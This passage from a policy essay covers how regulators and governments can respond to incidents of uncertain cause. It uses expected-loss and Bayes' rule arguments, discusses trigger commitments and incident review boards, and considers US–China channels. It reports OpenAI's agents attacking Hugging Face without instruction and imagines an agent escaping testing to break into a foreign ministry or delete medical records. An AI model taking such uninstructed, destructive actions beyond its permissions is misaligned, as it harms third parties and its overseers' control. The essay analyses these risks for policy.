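With the same figures and p = 0.5, a regulator who learned the cause for certain would reduce her expected loss from 66 to 40, so certainty is worth 26 units. Real investigations make mistakes, so suppose one gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever cause is true. If it finds misuse, p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 by Bayes' rule, and the regulator limits access, with an expected loss of 100 − 60 × 0.8 = 52. If it finds uninstructed action, she chooses containment and testing, and the expected loss is again 52. The investigation is therefore worth 66 − 52 = 14 units.

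The investigation is worth nothing if its accuracy is below about 57%, because the regulator would choose logging whatever the result. It is also worth less if she is already fairly sure of the cause. At p = 0.9, access limits have an expected loss of 46, so even knowing the cause for certain would reduce her expected loss by only 6 units.

Waiting also does harm. The FAA took 18 days to present a preliminary explanation, and its contractor still disagrees about the details. If each week of delay does 3 units of harm, an investigation with 80% accuracy is worth waiting 18 days for (about 8 units) but not five weeks (15 units). A regulator can avoid some of this harm by starting with shared logging and changing course once the findings arrive, as long as the change is easy to make.

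The best choice can change considerably if one of the harms is irreversible. Suppose an uncontained agent could destroy medical records that have no backup. If the cause turns out to be uninstructed action, the loss from access limits might then be 400 instead of 100. The loss from logging might rise from 66 to 200, since investigators could use a log to find out who deleted the records but not to restore them. If the other figures stay the same, containment and testing is the best choice until p reaches about 0.82, so a regulator could be fairly confident that criminals were responsible and still be right to contain the agents first. If misuse were the irreversible danger, as with a deliberately released virus, the same reasoning would favour access limits.

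The November outages also show that this calculation is too narrow, because it allows for only two causes. The best-supported explanations for the outages were a forgotten defect, a bad installation and a patch that went wrong, none of which is misuse or uninstructed action by an AI agent. A regulator who spent the week refining p would have been weighing two causes that probably did not apply. Of the three measures, only shared logging and reporting would clearly have helped, which is an argument for it that the loss figures leave out.

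### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for a wider version of this problem. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be left unprepared or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

Fast progress makes both mistakes more likely. A government that waited for Hong and colleagues' biology trial would have had good evidence, but about models that were going out of use. One that acted earlier would have had to rely largely on benchmark scores.

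Engineers who install security patches face a small version of the dilemma every day. Attackers may exploit a flaw before the patch is fully tested, but rushing the patch may cause an outage. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini interviewed, compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. The comparison works for serious flaws but is less convincing for the many minor ones, where the patch may be more dangerous than the flaw.

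The dilemma doesn't settle which mistake policymakers should risk, since people who want early action can cite it and so can people who want to wait. It can also give the impression that governments can only wait for evidence, when they can gather it by paying for tests or requiring companies to report incidents. These steps cost much less than a ban or a pause, and they make the next decision easier even if the danger turns out to be small.

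### Commitments with triggers

Governments and companies can also decide in advance how they will respond to a particular finding. A developer might promise to restrict access to its model within 48 hours if outside testers find that the model can break into a well-defended network without help. People who disagree about how likely that finding is can still agree on the response, because those who think it will never happen give up little by making the promise.

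A useful trigger specifies the test, the threshold, the person who decides whether the model has crossed it, and the deadline for acting. When the cause of an incident may be disputed for weeks, the trigger should depend on something easier to observe. For example, if two operators of critical services suffer major outages within a week, a rule might require both to give their logs and change histories to an independent board within 72 hours, even if nobody has shown that hackers or AI were involved.

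The United States already had something similar on paper, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021. It could examine "significant cyber incidents", which, as Hanson explains, are officially defined by their harm and don't require a hacker. But the board has been empty since January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its members during an investigation into Chinese hacking. It also had no power to demand documents, and only the president or one of two other senior officials could assign it a case. None of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage, so it might not have examined the November failures even with a full membership.

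Members of Congress have proposed replacements. On 17 November, Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Senator Ed Markey had proposed an independent board with subpoena power in September. Both bills were in committee when Hanson wrote, and either would have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

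The main objection to triggers is that whoever writes them can change them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company could reasonably argue that pausing alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead. But it already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a pledge that lapses under competition gives little protection in such a competitive industry.

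A developer sometimes has good reason to revise a trigger. METR's tests can't reliably measure the most capable models, so a commitment tied to a score on those tests would need a new threshold. The developer is probably correcting a mistake if it changes the threshold a year before its models approach it and outside reviewers agree, but probably avoiding the commitment if it makes the change alone, a week after a bad test result. Putting the trigger in law makes a late change harder, but the review board's history shows that a government can leave a rule in place and remove the people who would apply it.

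### When another state looks responsible

Mistaking the cause is most dangerous when one government is the victim and another is the suspect. Suppose an American company is testing an agent that escapes and breaks into a Chinese ministry's network. The ministry sees skilled hacking from American servers and has no access to the agent's instructions. It also knows that American intelligence agencies hack foreign governments, so an action nobody instructed would look very much like a deliberate attack.

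The American government might not know the truth either. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible. If China had complained during that week about a similar break-in, an American official could have honestly but wrongly denied that any American organisation was involved. If China had later traced the agent, the denial would have looked like a lie.

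Denials are weak evidence. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered the break-in. An innocent government would always deny it, and a guilty one would deny it perhaps 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the denial raises the probability of innocence only from 50% to 51%. If the Americans also stop the agent within an hour and hand over its logs, and the Chinese consider this 10 times more likely from an innocent government than from a guilty one, the probability rises to about 91%. These figures are also illustrative, and a suspicious government might give the logs less weight because they can be forged. Logs may also contain secrets about the model or the company's defences, so even an innocent American government would have a reason to withhold them.

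The earlier point about irreversible harm applies even more strongly between states. In the November example, the analyst put the probability of an attack at 34% when she knew only about the cluster. That would justify raising the alert level, preserving logs and asking other governments what they knew, but not retaliation, which couldn't be undone once the router fault was found. Rubio publicly ruled out another state's involvement while travelling in Asia with the president. If he had hinted that another state was responsible, a router failure in Arkansas could have caused a diplomatic crisis before the FAA explained it.

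A direct channel between governments could shorten this period of uncertainty. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

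The channel was announced seven weeks before the FAA grounded flights on 13 November. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either government has since staffed or tested it. The two countries have had earlier channels that failed when they were needed. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China had declined a request for a call between the two defence chiefs.

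Technical staff may be more willing than ministers to answer quickly, particularly if the first message doesn't have to assign blame. An American official could report that an agent running on servers in Virginia is inside a Chinese hospital's network, give the addresses it is using, and say that its operator is shutting it down. The hospital could check within minutes whether the traffic had stopped, long before anyone knew why the agent had entered the network.
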